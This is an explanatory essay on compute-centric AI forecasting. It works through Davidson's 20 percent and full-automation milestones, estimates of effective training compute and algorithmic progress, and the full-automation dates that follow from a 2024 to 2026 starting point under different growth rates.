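# What placing 20 percent automation in the mid-2020s implies for full-automation dates

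## What do "20 percent" and "full" automation mean in compute-based forecasts?

Compute-based forecasts use the amount of computation that goes into training artificial intelligence to estimate when it will be able to do a given share of human work. An AI system learns from data during a training run, which can use thousands of chips for months, and larger runs have generally produced more capable systems. A forecaster can estimate when AI will be able to do all human thinking work by estimating how large a run that would take and how fast the largest runs are growing.

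Much of the vocabulary comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson asked how many years would separate AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks from AI that could readily automate all of them. An earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, known as Bio Anchors, had used comparisons with biology to estimate the computation needed for a single threshold, AI that transforms the economy. Davidson added the lower 20 percent threshold. This matters for dating full automation because AI reaches the lower threshold first, and people can argue about whether it already has. Davidson's main scenarios put that threshold in the 2030s, so anyone who thinks the AI systems of 2024 to 2026 already meet it starts the count toward full automation about ten years sooner.

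### Training compute and effective compute

Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. According to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the largest run at the time of writing used about 3e24 FLOP, a 3 followed by 24 zeros. Forecasters compare such numbers in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so going from 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP is an increase of two OOMs, or a hundredfold.

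A raw count of FLOP misses part of the progress, because researchers keep finding algorithms that get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this. For the largest training run in any year,

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run.

"Software" here means how many times more efficient algorithms are than those of a chosen base year. If 2025 algorithms need a tenth as many operations as 2020 algorithms did, each FLOP in 2025 counts as ten, and a run of 1e25 physical FLOP counts as 1e26 effective FLOP. The other two factors, how much computing a dollar buys and how many dollars a developer is willing to spend, are multiplied together to give the physical FLOP.

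The measure depends on Davidson's strong assumption that some amount of computation, however large, would have been enough to train AI for every cognitive task using the ideas of 2020 and a few years of experiments, and that all later research only reduces that amount. It therefore can't represent a discovery that no amount of 2020-style training could replace. It also doesn't include training data as a separate input.

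### The two milestones

Davidson uses "cognitive task" to mean any part of a job that the human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. This includes much more than office work. A plumber is doing cognitive tasks when he looks at a leak, decides what is wrong and chooses his next movement. Only the physical movement is not a cognitive task.

Tasks count according to the money people earned by doing them in 2020:

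weight of a task = pay earned while doing that task ÷ all pay earned.

Twenty percent of tasks means the tasks that accounted for a fifth of pay in 2020, not a fifth of all tasks on a list or a fifth of jobs. The *Takeoff speeds report* also breaks work down into the smallest subtasks, so AI could reach 20 percent without any occupation disappearing. The set of tasks stays fixed at 2020 even though new tasks keep appearing in the economy, a weakness that Davidson acknowledges.

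"Readily" means that it would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their work so that AI could do the task, and that they could finish within a year if they made it a priority. An AI that could handle insurance claims only after an insurer had spent five years rebuilding its systems would not qualify.

AI can perform a task once a single system does it well enough. Automating the task also requires enough chips to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI automates email only when it can write more than a billion equally good ones a day. Davidson uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can perform every cognitive task, while full automation also requires enough chips to replace everyone who does those tasks. In most of Davidson's simulations the difference hardly matters, because a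 world with enough compute to train AGI has plenty left over to run it. The difference does matter if full automation needs fairly little training compute, which is also the case in which an early date for full automation is most likely.

Davidson calls the choice of 20 percent as the starting point fairly arbitrary. A threshold of 5 percent seemed too low because one isolated success, such as driving, might be enough to reach it. At 50 percent, AI might already be transforming the economy, so starting the count there would miss much of the period of interest.

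World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it paid for labour, so the labour in 20 percent of tasks was worth about $10 trillion a year, or $0.5 trillion for each 1 percent. Davidson notes that $10 trillion may be a bit high, since many tasks have a physical part that AI alone would not do, but also that AI might produce more than the workers it replaced. A simplified version of Davidson's growth model gives a larger effect. When AI takes over 20 percent of tasks, people can move to the other 80 percent, which raises output by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Output could approach double its old level if AI then did vastly more of the automated work than people used to. That version leaves out machines and buildings and assumes that workers change tasks without delay. The $10 trillion is best taken as an indication of scale. No statistical office publishes the share of tasks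 that AI could readily automate, and Davidson concedes that it will be hard to measure, which is one reason forecasters can disagree about what share the same AI systems could automate.

### What AI could do, what it does, and what it does for AI research

The 20 percent point refers to the share of tasks AI could readily automate, which is usually larger than the share companies have so far handed over to it. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that it would take about three years to go from AI that could automate 20 percent of tasks to AI that could automate all of them, but about ten years to go from AI actually being used in 20 percent of tasks to its being used in more than 95 percent. The second guess assumes that AI does what its makers intend. The second period is longer because new technologies spread slowly, workers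 and organisations resist replacement, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions.

So low revenue or slow adoption cannot by itself show that AI is short of 20 percent, although Davidson relied on market figures to judge that the AI of 2023 could automate less than 1 percent. Heavy use doesn't prove that AI has reached 20 percent either, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with most of a day's work may still be doing most of that work.

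A third quantity is the share of AI research that AI can do, which people at AI companies know best. Davidson expected this share to be higher than the economy-wide share because programming offers plenty of training data, the work needs little contact with the physical world, and researchers face few regulations and will first automate the work they know. Davidson guessed that when AI could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks across the economy, it could automate between 20 percent (a cautious guess) and 40 percent (a somewhat aggressive one) of the cognitive tasks in AI research. An AI company's report that its systems do a fifth of its research would therefore be consistent with an economy-wide share well below 20 percent.

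Headlines about near-full automation can cause the same confusion. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, forecasts only the automation of AI research and development. Its model doesn't represent the wider economy's effects on AI progress, and its date is not a forecast of when AI could take over law, medicine or accounting.

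### Distance divided by speed

Once both milestones are amounts of effective compute, the time between them follows from a simple rule:

years from 20 percent to full automation ≈ gap in OOMs ÷ growth of effective compute in OOMs per year.

Davidson defines the effective FLOP gap as how many times more effective compute full automation needs than 20 percent automation. Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates.

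The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a hypothetical example in which some weaker AI takes 1e30 effective FLOP to train and full capability takes 1e36, a gap of six orders of magnitude (OOMs). Spending grows at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year, and hardware and software grow at 40 percent each. These rates sum to 110 percent, which multiplies effective compute by about three every year, or adds about 0.48 OOMs. At that rate, crossing the gap takes roughly 13 years.

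Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, show how much the crossing time depends on the size of the gap and the yearly growth rate. In the middle case, a gap of 3.5 OOMs and growth of 1.3 OOMs a year (0.3 from spending, 0.2 from cheaper computing and 0.8 from algorithms) give a crossing time of about three years. A gap of one OOM with growth of two OOMs a year takes six months to cross, while a gap of eight OOMs with growth of half an OOM a year takes 16 years. None of these cases requires a sudden leap in what AI can do.

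The speed in the rule has to be an average over the whole gap because it will change along the way. Developers can raise it for a while by putting a larger share of the world's AI chips into one run, but it slows once there is little left to add. AI that does part of the research counters this by speeding up the next round. Davidson's simplest calculation leaves out that feedback and has growth starting at 0.7 OOMs a year and falling to 0.4. At an average of 0.5, a gap of four OOMs takes eight years. Including the feedback and more detail on investment shortens that to about five.

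### Where Davidson put the two points

Davidson's best guess was that full automation would take 1e36 effective FLOP. Cotra's median for AI that would transform the economy was 1e35, and Davidson added an order of magnitude (OOM) because doing every cognitive task is harder. Davidson got the figure for 20 percent automation, 1e32, by subtracting four OOMs from the full-automation figure, not by measuring what AI at that scale can do. The four-OOM gap was based on weak evidence about brains and AI performance, and Davidson thought anything from one to eight OOMs was possible. As a check, Davidson also looked at the systems of the day, which suggested that 20 percent automation should take more than 1e27 effective FLOP and probably more than 1e28. The largest training run of the time used 3e24 FLOP, about 7.5 OOMs below the 20 percent figure and 11.5 below the figure for full automation.

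The years come from the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson's simulation of investment, AI progress and automation, which the research group Epoch AI coded and put online (*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). Its default run reaches 20 percent automation in about 2036 and full automation in about 2040, but other dates are also attributed to Davidson. The written report gives 2044 for full automation with the best-guess inputs. It adds that the best-guess dates move about five years earlier if AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer about each task, which may explain the earlier default. Two pages of the model's website, *Monte Carlo analysis* and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, give medians from thousands of runs with randomly drawn inputs, but the medians on the two pages differ.

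| Run | 20 percent point | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Default run of the online model | about 2036 | about 2040 |
| *Monte Carlo analysis*, median | 2038.3 | 2043.3 |
| Davidson, best-guess inputs | about 2039 (2044 less five years) | 2044 |
| *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, median | not given | 2045 |

The median time from 20 percent to full automation is 2.9 years in the second row's runs, even though the row's median dates for the two milestones are five years apart. The run with the median date for 20 percent automation need not be the run with the median date for full automation. A few runs also take very long to get from 20 percent to full automation, which raises the mean time to 5.1 years. A full-automation date calculated by adding three years to a 20 percent date therefore rests on a different statistic from the full-automation date in the table.

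Davidson's report and the online model also differ in their units, with the report counting effective FLOP in 2020 algorithms and the online model stating the same 1e36 in 2022 algorithms. Algorithms improved in between, so the online threshold is higher. It is 1.7 times as high if algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, which is Davidson's cautious assumption, and four times as high if it doubled every year. At half an OOM of growth a year, the difference amounts to between six months and a little over a year, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. But any effective-compute figure for a recent system still needs a base year before it can be compared with 1e32.

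The random runs give a much wider range of dates than the medians suggest. One in a hundred had AI able to automate 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks by late 2024, and one in ten had it by the second half of 2027, but one in five did not reach that point until after 2058. A date between 2024 and 2026 would be among the earliest tenth of the runs.

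## How large were the training runs of 2024 to 2026, and how fast is effective compute growing?

Davidson's 20 percent point is an amount of effective compute, so anyone who wants to place the AI systems of 2024 to 2026 on the same scale has to know how large their training runs were. Many developers don't disclose enough to tell. Epoch AI estimates the figure from whatever a company has made public. If it knows how many parameters a model has (the adjustable numbers inside it) and how many tokens, or word fragments, the model learned from, the usual formula is

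training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8e25 FLOP of training compute. For some other models, Epoch AI estimates compute from the number of chips and how long they ran. Where a company has disclosed neither set of figures, Epoch AI uses the model's test scores and estimates from how much compute other models needed to reach them. When it tested this last method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of more than four in one case.

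### The runs from GPT-4 to late 2026

| Model | Released | Estimated training FLOP | Multiple of 1e26 | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 0.2 | low precision |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8e25 | 0.4 | low precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6e25 | 0.4 | low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 0.4 | high precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4e25 | 0.6 | low precision |
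| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 4.6 | high precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | 1.5 | speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5e26 | 5 | none given |

The figure of 1e26 FLOP fits 2025 better than 2024. The 2024 models in the table fell short of it by a factor of about 2.5. GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 are within a factor of two of it, and xAI's two Grok models are at nearly five times that figure. Some of these estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's database treats a "speculative" figure as accurate to within a factor of 30 in either direction. For Claude Opus 4, that would mean a range of 5e24 to 4.5e27, although the note beside the estimate narrows it to between 5e25 and 2e26.

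Much less is known about the training runs of 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Companies have very probably done larger ones since, because they have the hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts updated in November 2026, the largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 1e15 operations a second, so at a third of its top speed that site would perform 1e27 FLOP in a little over three weeks. Informal guesses put the largest runs of 2026 at about 1e27 FLOP. But the sizes of the runs behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index in November 2026, can still only be guessed.

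### From physical to effective compute

If algorithms improve by the same factor every year, the conversion is

effective FLOP = physical FLOP × (yearly gain from algorithms)^(years since the base year).

An early-2025 update of the Full Takeoff Model estimated Llama 3.1 405B's training compute at about 5e26 effective FLOP in 2022 algorithms. It started from about 3e25 physical FLOP and assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. The implied multiplier of about 17 corresponds to a little more than two and a half years of tripling. Counting only the two years from mid-2022 to Llama 3.1's release would give a multiplier of nine, or 2.7e26 effective FLOP. The update also put OpenAI's o1 at about 1e27 effective FLOP, on weaker evidence, since it used the price OpenAI charged customers as a clue to the model's size.

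The choice of base year and yearly gain affects effective compute far more than the error in the physical figure does. The figures below give the effective compute of a run of 1e26 physical FLOP at the start of 2025 under several assumptions. The slowest rate is Davidson's cautious one.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective FLOP, 2022 algorithms | Effective FLOP, 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
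| 1.3 times | 2.3e26 | 4e26 |
| 2.1 times | 9e26 | 4e27 |
| 3 times | 2.7e27 | 2.4e28 |
| 5 times | 1.3e28 | 3e29 |

Estimates of the same training run's size can differ by up to three orders of magnitude depending on how compute is counted, so "1e26" in one forecast can mean a very different amount of computing from "1e26" in another. If the figure is in effective FLOP relative to 2022 algorithms, and algorithms triple in efficiency each year, a developer at the start of 2025 could have reached it with 3.7e24 physical FLOP, less than a fifth of what GPT-4 took.

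The yearly multiplier is an average, and a particular model can be more than an OOM away from it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025 by their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of each FLOP as the small developers the study used as its baseline. Even after allowing for the developer and the release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

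### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

The estimates in the first table are meant to cover the final training run. For most of the period, that was mainly pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Newer models then go through a good deal of reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Producing the attempts also takes compute, which is left out if only pretraining is counted.

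Reasoning models such as o1 also write out long chains of thought before they answer. This uses compute every time somebody asks a question, and it raises test scores without enlarging the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but made models much more expensive to run. A forecaster who accepts this estimate can add one OOM to o1's effective compute, but not if the forecast counts only operations spent in training. Epoch AI gives no figure for o1 or its successor o3, because its method of working back from test scores fails when part of the score comes from longer thinking.

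The size of a model's final training run can be a misleading measure of the compute used to develop it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to scale up the later stages of training productively, and competition left little time to do so. But OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar problem, because the smaller model's total leaves out the larger model's training.

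### How fast the largest runs have grown

*Trends in AI* puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at five times a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs, and Epoch AI's September summary gives a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six times. Growth in spending and chip performance implies a similar rate. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and since 2023 the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year, which together give a factor of 5.2. Grok-3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came 23 months later, which is also a factor of five a year.

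The evidence for that rate is thin after Grok-3. Grok 4 was hardly any larger, and growth of five times a year from GPT-4 would put the largest run at the end of 2026 at about 9e27 FLOP, well above the informal guesses. Companies had reasons to pause, since they reportedly stopped seeing enough return from larger pretraining runs in late 2024 and many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts. But spending has kept rising quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing four times a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's compute spending is growing three times a year. That money also pays for serving customers and running experiments, so the totals don't show how large any one training run was.

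The world's stock of AI computing power has grown more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI found that the stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only by using a larger share of them or by lasting longer, and neither can continue indefinitely. Someone forecasting from 2026 might therefore reasonably use an annual growth factor closer to 2.6 than to five.

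### The dispute over algorithms

The other half of effective compute is much harder to measure. Researchers usually estimate it from how much less compute a model needs each year to reach the same performance. Many forecasts assume a gain of about threefold a year, a figure that comes from a 2024 analysis, led by Anson Ho, of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives that analysis's result as a halving of the required compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That equals a gain of 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also draws on a 2024 study for its range of two to six times a year.

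Newer models have nearly always used both better algorithms and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from each. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two by training small models with and without particular innovations and measuring how much compute each innovation saved. Most saved little. All the changes together made the small models 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

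They found instead that the largest gain depended on scale. Around 2017 the field began to replace an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments the transformer's advantage was 7.9 times at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one, and it kept widening as the models grew. If that trend is extended to 1.3e22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, the advantage of early transformers would be 352 times. A better balance between model size and data multiplies the gain by 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplies it by 2.6. The total is about 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year, compared with the 22,000 times found in the 2024 analysis.

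If most of the gain from algorithms appears only as runs get larger, a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too, so a forecaster couldn't hold one rate constant while reducing the other. The measured rate also depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same efficient design. The efficiency of these models relative to the LSTM appears to grow 63 percent a year, but relative to an ordinary transformer it stays constant at a factor of two. The study's weakness is that it extrapolates far beyond its largest model, which had 29 million parameters, more than ten thousand times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. It also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

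Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached a higher figure with more recent models. They put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 tests, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find k they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since the members of a family differ in size but share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But each family contained only four models, and the answer swings with the choice of family: five times a year with the first Llama models, four with Llama 2 and 20 with Llama 3.1. The full range runs from one to 50.

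Mertens and colleagues found that improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5 times a year. But they attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, partly because they estimate that the top model's compute rose almost 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The 5,000-fold figure looks too high. Llama 2 70B took about 8e23 FLOP by the formula above, so on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 the increase was closer to 80-fold, and algorithms would then account for much more of the performance.

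There is also evidence for slow progress. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used several thousand models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score a developer could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six tests, limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones with an error below 2 percent. The limit kept rising only in mathematical reasoning. If algorithms had been tripling in efficiency on all tasks, later models should have exceeded the old limits on most of the tests.

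At the other extreme, *The Closing Window* (2026) puts published estimates at three to 60 times a year. Epoch AI found that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by nine to 900 times a year, depending on the level. That doesn't by itself support the top of the published range, because prices also fall with better chips, changes in what companies charge, and small models that have learned from large ones. Tadepalli reports that, with hardware gains removed, algorithms account for a fall of about three times a year for openly available models. Averaging four kinds of estimate, Tadepalli gets the equivalent of 2.5 times a year, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5. About three times a year therefore still seems a fair central figure for a fixed level of performance, though two and six are both easy to defend.

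### The combined rate

The first three rows below show growth rates that forecasters have used for effective compute. The last two combine Epoch AI's trend in the compute used for training runs with a low and a high estimate of algorithmic progress.

| Source of the rate | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Full Takeoff Model, 2023 | about 1.9 times | about 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 0.4 |
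| Early-2025 update of that model | 4 to 5 times | 3 times | about 12 times | 1.1 |
| METR, February 2026 | 2.6 times | 5 times | 13 times | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI with Gundlach and colleagues | 5 times | 2.1 times | about 10 times | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI with Ho and colleagues | 5 times | 6 times | 30 times | 1.5 |

The near agreement between the early-2025 update and METR's model is partly coincidence. Compute grows faster than algorithms improve in the update, but more slowly in METR's model, and METR calls its own estimates of algorithmic progress highly uncertain. Combining the slower figure from each, 2.6 times for compute and 2.1 for algorithms, gives only 5.5 times a year, or 0.7 OOMs. Even that is nearly twice as fast as growth in the 2023 online model, so measured growth implies earlier dates for any given requirement, regardless of what share of work one thinks AI can do.

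Test scores provide a rough check. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Dividing by their value of k converts this to growth in effective compute of about 26 times a year, or 1.4 OOMs, which is towards the top of the range in the table. They also found that progress had sped up, with the best fit showing 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after. The same conversion gives growth of about 8 times a year before the break and 60 times after.

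The Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the same approach to newer models, shows a similar contrast on a different scale. *Trends in AI* reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models that do not reason at length. Some of the newer models' gains come from compute they use while answering, and the conversion relies on Llama models that answered without long reasoning, so the difference does not show that growth in effective training compute has doubled. Davidson's formula counts only what goes into training, so the slower rates in the table are safer to use.

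## What date follows from a 20 percent point in 2024 to 2026, and from a later one?

Anyone who thinks AI can already automate 20 percent of cognitive work can turn that judgement into a date for full automation:

full-automation date = date of the 20 percent point + gap in OOMs ÷ growth in OOMs per year.

Suppose the 20 percent point fell at the start of 2025 and the gap to full automation is four OOMs of effective compute, Davidson's best guess. If effective compute grows twelvefold (1.08 OOMs) a year, the rate in the early-2025 update of the Full Takeoff Model, crossing the gap takes 4 ÷ 1.08 = 3.7 years, and full automation comes in late 2028. At 0.5 OOMs a year, Davidson's average for growth driven by human investment alone, crossing it takes eight years, until 2033. At 0.4, the rate in the 2023 online model, it takes ten years, until 2035.

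These dates, like the others calculated from the formula, illustrate what the inputs imply and are not forecasts by Davidson or anyone else whose figures they use. They leave out any help that AI gives to AI research, which would make the dates earlier. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study of how far present trends can continue, gives no date for AI that can do every cognitive task, on the grounds that nobody knows how much more scaling it would take.

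### The gap and the growth rate

With the 20 percent point at the start of 2025, the formula gives these dates for full automation across Davidson's range of one to eight OOMs:

| Gap | At 1.08 OOMs a year | At 0.5 OOMs a year | At 0.4 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | late 2025 | 2027 | mid-2027 |
| 2 OOMs | late 2026 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 4 OOMs | late 2028 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 6 OOMs | mid-2030 | 2037 | 2040 |
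| 8 OOMs | mid-2032 | 2041 | 2045 |

A 20 percent point at the start of 2024 makes every date a year earlier, and one at the start of 2026 makes every date a year later.

The size of the gap affects the date much less when growth is fast. Going from the smallest gap to the largest delays the date by six and a half years at the fastest growth rate and by more than 17 years at the slowest. The two earliest dates have already passed, and no AI system released by December 2026 can do all cognitive work. So if the 20 percent point was at the start of 2025, the gap must be more than two orders of magnitude, or growth must be slower than twelvefold a year.

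The dates in the fast column also require a great deal of hardware. If the largest run at the start of 2025 used 1e26 physical FLOP and runs grow fourfold a year, as in the early-2025 update, crossing a four-OOM gap would take a run of about 1.7e28 physical FLOP in late 2028. That looks feasible, because Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, and at a third of its top speed it could do such a run in a little over five months. A six-OOM gap would take about 2.2e29 FLOP in mid-2030, some 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers that technically possible by 2030 but doubts whether investment will keep up. The bottom of the fast column is the least believable, because an eight-OOM gap would require growth to hold until 2032.

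Almost two years have passed since the start of 2025, so part of the gap should already be closed. If the informal guesses of 1e27 FLOP for the largest runs of 2026 are right, physical compute has grown by one OOM from the 1e26 starting point. Algorithmic efficiency, tripling each year, adds another 0.95 over the two years. That leaves about two of the four OOMs to cross after the end of 2026. At 1.08 OOMs a year the date is still late 2028, but at 0.5 it is early 2031, two years sooner than in the table, because growth in 2025 and 2026 was faster than 0.5. So 2033 is probably too late for someone who accepts both the 2025 point and the four-OOM gap, unless growth falls below 0.5 OOMs a year.

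### Moving the 20 percent point later

Many people doubt that the systems of 2025 could automate anything like a fifth of cognitive work. With the gap still at four OOMs, later 20 percent points give these dates:

| 20 percent point (start of year) | At 1.08 OOMs a year | At 0.5 OOMs a year | At 0.4 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | late 2028 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 2028 | late 2031 | 2036 | 2038 |
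| 2030 | late 2033 | 2038 | 2040 |
| 2036 | late 2039 | 2044 | 2046 |

Within any column, each year of delay in reaching 20 percent makes the full-automation date exactly one year later. The 2036 row uses the 20 percent date from the online model's default run. That run reaches full automation earlier than in the two slower columns because it includes AI's help with research.

A later crossing is likely to be slower, which reading down a column doesn't account for. If the 20 percent point comes in 2030 and growth is then 0.5 OOMs a year, the crossing takes eight years instead of 3.7, and full automation comes in 2038. That is about nine years after the late-2028 date. Five of those years come from the later 20 percent point and about four from the slower crossing.

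One reason to expect this is that developers can't keep raising the share of the world's AI chips they use for their largest training run. In 2023 Davidson estimated that this share could still grow by three to four orders of magnitude, but that only one to two of those would remain by 2030. If AI reaches 20 percent early, developers can cross much of the gap to full automation by raising the share, but if it gets there late, they will have used up most of that increase and will have to wait for more chips, better chips and better algorithms.

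The slowdown might also come partway through the crossing. In that case

full-automation date = date of the slowdown + (gap − OOMs already crossed) ÷ slower rate.

The next dates assume a four-OOM gap and growth that drops from 1.08 OOMs a year to 0.5 at the start of either 2028 or 2030.

| 20 percent point (start of year) | Growth slows in 2028 | Growth slows in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | mid-2029 | late 2028 |
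| 2026 | late 2031 | late 2029 |
| 2028 | 2036 | late 2033 |
| 2030 | 2038 | 2038 |
| 2036 | 2044 | 2044 |

If the slowdown comes between the 20 percent point and full automation, reaching the 20 percent point a year later delays full automation by 1.08 ÷ 0.5 = 2.2 years. Growth covers 1.08 OOMs in a fast year, and the same distance has to be covered later at 0.5 OOMs a year. If growth slows in 2028, for example, moving the 20 percent point from the start of 2025 to the start of 2026 pushes full automation from mid-2029 to late 2031. A seemingly minor disagreement over whether AI could automate a fifth of cognitive work in 2025 or only in 2026 can therefore matter quite a lot.

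### When growth might slow

Most estimates that expect a slowdown put it between 2027 and 2030, and the most common reason is money. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute each year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If two companies start with a fifth of the total and keep growing at those relative rates, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock.

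Fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Spending in 2026 is already approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of world output, and it takes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the construction. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. It doesn't expect progress to stop, though, because even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips for years and the chips would keep getting better.

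The date of the slowdown therefore depends partly on where the 20 percent point is. In Davidson's model, investors raise their spending sharply once AI can readily automate about 6 percent of tasks. If AI passed 20 percent in 2025, it could already do work worth something like $10 trillion a year, which would easily justify a trillion dollars of annual investment. If AI is still far short of 20 percent, investors are more likely to be disappointed. An early 20 percent point therefore fits better with the fast column and a late one with the slow columns, which pushes the two camps' dates further apart. But developers need paying customers, and adoption takes time. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but that is still far below what the industry is spending.

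Construction times could also slow progress. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long it takes to add computing power at different scales, once a developer has decided to expand. Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands of them takes about half a year. A very large data centre takes two to three years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year, and investors will probably want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next. The trend at the time implied that a developer would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing hardware around 2030, but Epoch AI put the date at about 2035 after accounting for the longer waits.

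That slowdown has not yet shown up in spending. The 2025 estimate was based on OpenAI's compute growing 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The estimate also covered a developer's whole stock of compute, while Epoch AI expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two as developers gave them a larger share of that stock.

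Training runs cannot grow faster than installed computing power indefinitely. According to Epoch AI, a single frontier training run in 2025 used about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI computing power while it was running. Davidson expected the share to reach about 10 percent within a few years of investors recognizing AI's potential. If runs grow four- to fivefold a year and installed capacity grows 2.3-fold, as *AI in 2030* projects, the share would reach 10 percent between mid-2027 and early 2028. Developers could go higher, but each further doubling of the share would take chips away from paying customers and experiments.

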